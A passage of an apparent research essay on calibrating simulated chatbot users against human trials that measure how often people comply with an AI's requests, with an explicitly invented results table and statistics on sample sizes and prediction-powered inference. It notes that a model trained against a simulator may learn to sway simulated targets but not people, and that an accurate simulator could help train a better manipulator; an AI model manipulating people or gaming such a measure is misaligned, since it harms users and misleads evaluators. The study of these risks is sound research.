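Researchers can begin the calibration with existing data. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people enjoyed a warm AI less over time but became sadder about the conversations ending. Simulated users should show the same pattern over twenty sessions. If they enjoy every session equally, or lose interest in everything at once, researchers have little reason to trust how they respond to requests made in late sessions. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) provides a framework for comparing simulated and real chatbot users on eight dimensions, which could show where their conversations differ.

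The next step is to simulate a human trial before anyone has seen its results. Here are invented results for two simulators:

| | Comply on day 1 | Comply on day 14 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 21% | 11 points |
| Simulator A | 35% | 47% | 12 points |
| Simulator B | 12% | 14% | 2 points |

Simulator B is closer on both days, but Simulator A predicts much better how much the two weeks add. A would be more useful for studying timing, provided its compliance rates were not reported as estimates of human compliance. The trial should include at least one partner that only repeats its request, since a simulator that pays this partner as often as a skilled one is unfit for ranking models.

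Testing whether a simulator ranks models in the same order as human trials requires several models. A random ordering of three models would be correct one time in six, while a random ordering of five would be correct one time in 120. The human results are also uncertain. With 200 people per model and compliance around 20%, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a trial of that size is too small to check the order of models whose rates are closer than that.

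A calibrated simulator might also reduce the number of people needed. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines this for digital twins, simulated versions of particular survey participants, using 12 comparisons from a dataset of 2,058 Americans. One method it tests, prediction-powered inference, uses real answers to correct the simulated ones. Suppose the twins of a large population comply 40% of the time. For the 200 people who take part, the twins' compliance rate is 42%, but the people's is only 20%. Subtracting that 22-point error from 40% gives a corrected population estimate of 18%.

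The number of participants that simulated twins can replace depends on the correlation, *ρ*, between what each person does and what that person's twin does. Even with unlimited twins, researchers need at least 1 − *ρ*² of the original human sample to keep the same precision. A correlation of 0.5 would let them drop at most a quarter of the participants, and dropping half would require a correlation of about 0.71. A correlation that high is hard to reach when the outcome is whether someone agrees to a single request.

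A simulator's calibration also goes out of date, because a new model may write in a way that sways simulated targets but not people, or the reverse. The first is more likely if developers trained the model against a simulator. Researchers should therefore repeat a small human trial whenever a new model scores far outside the range they have already checked. They should also restrict access to an accurate simulator, because someone could use it to train a better manipulator.
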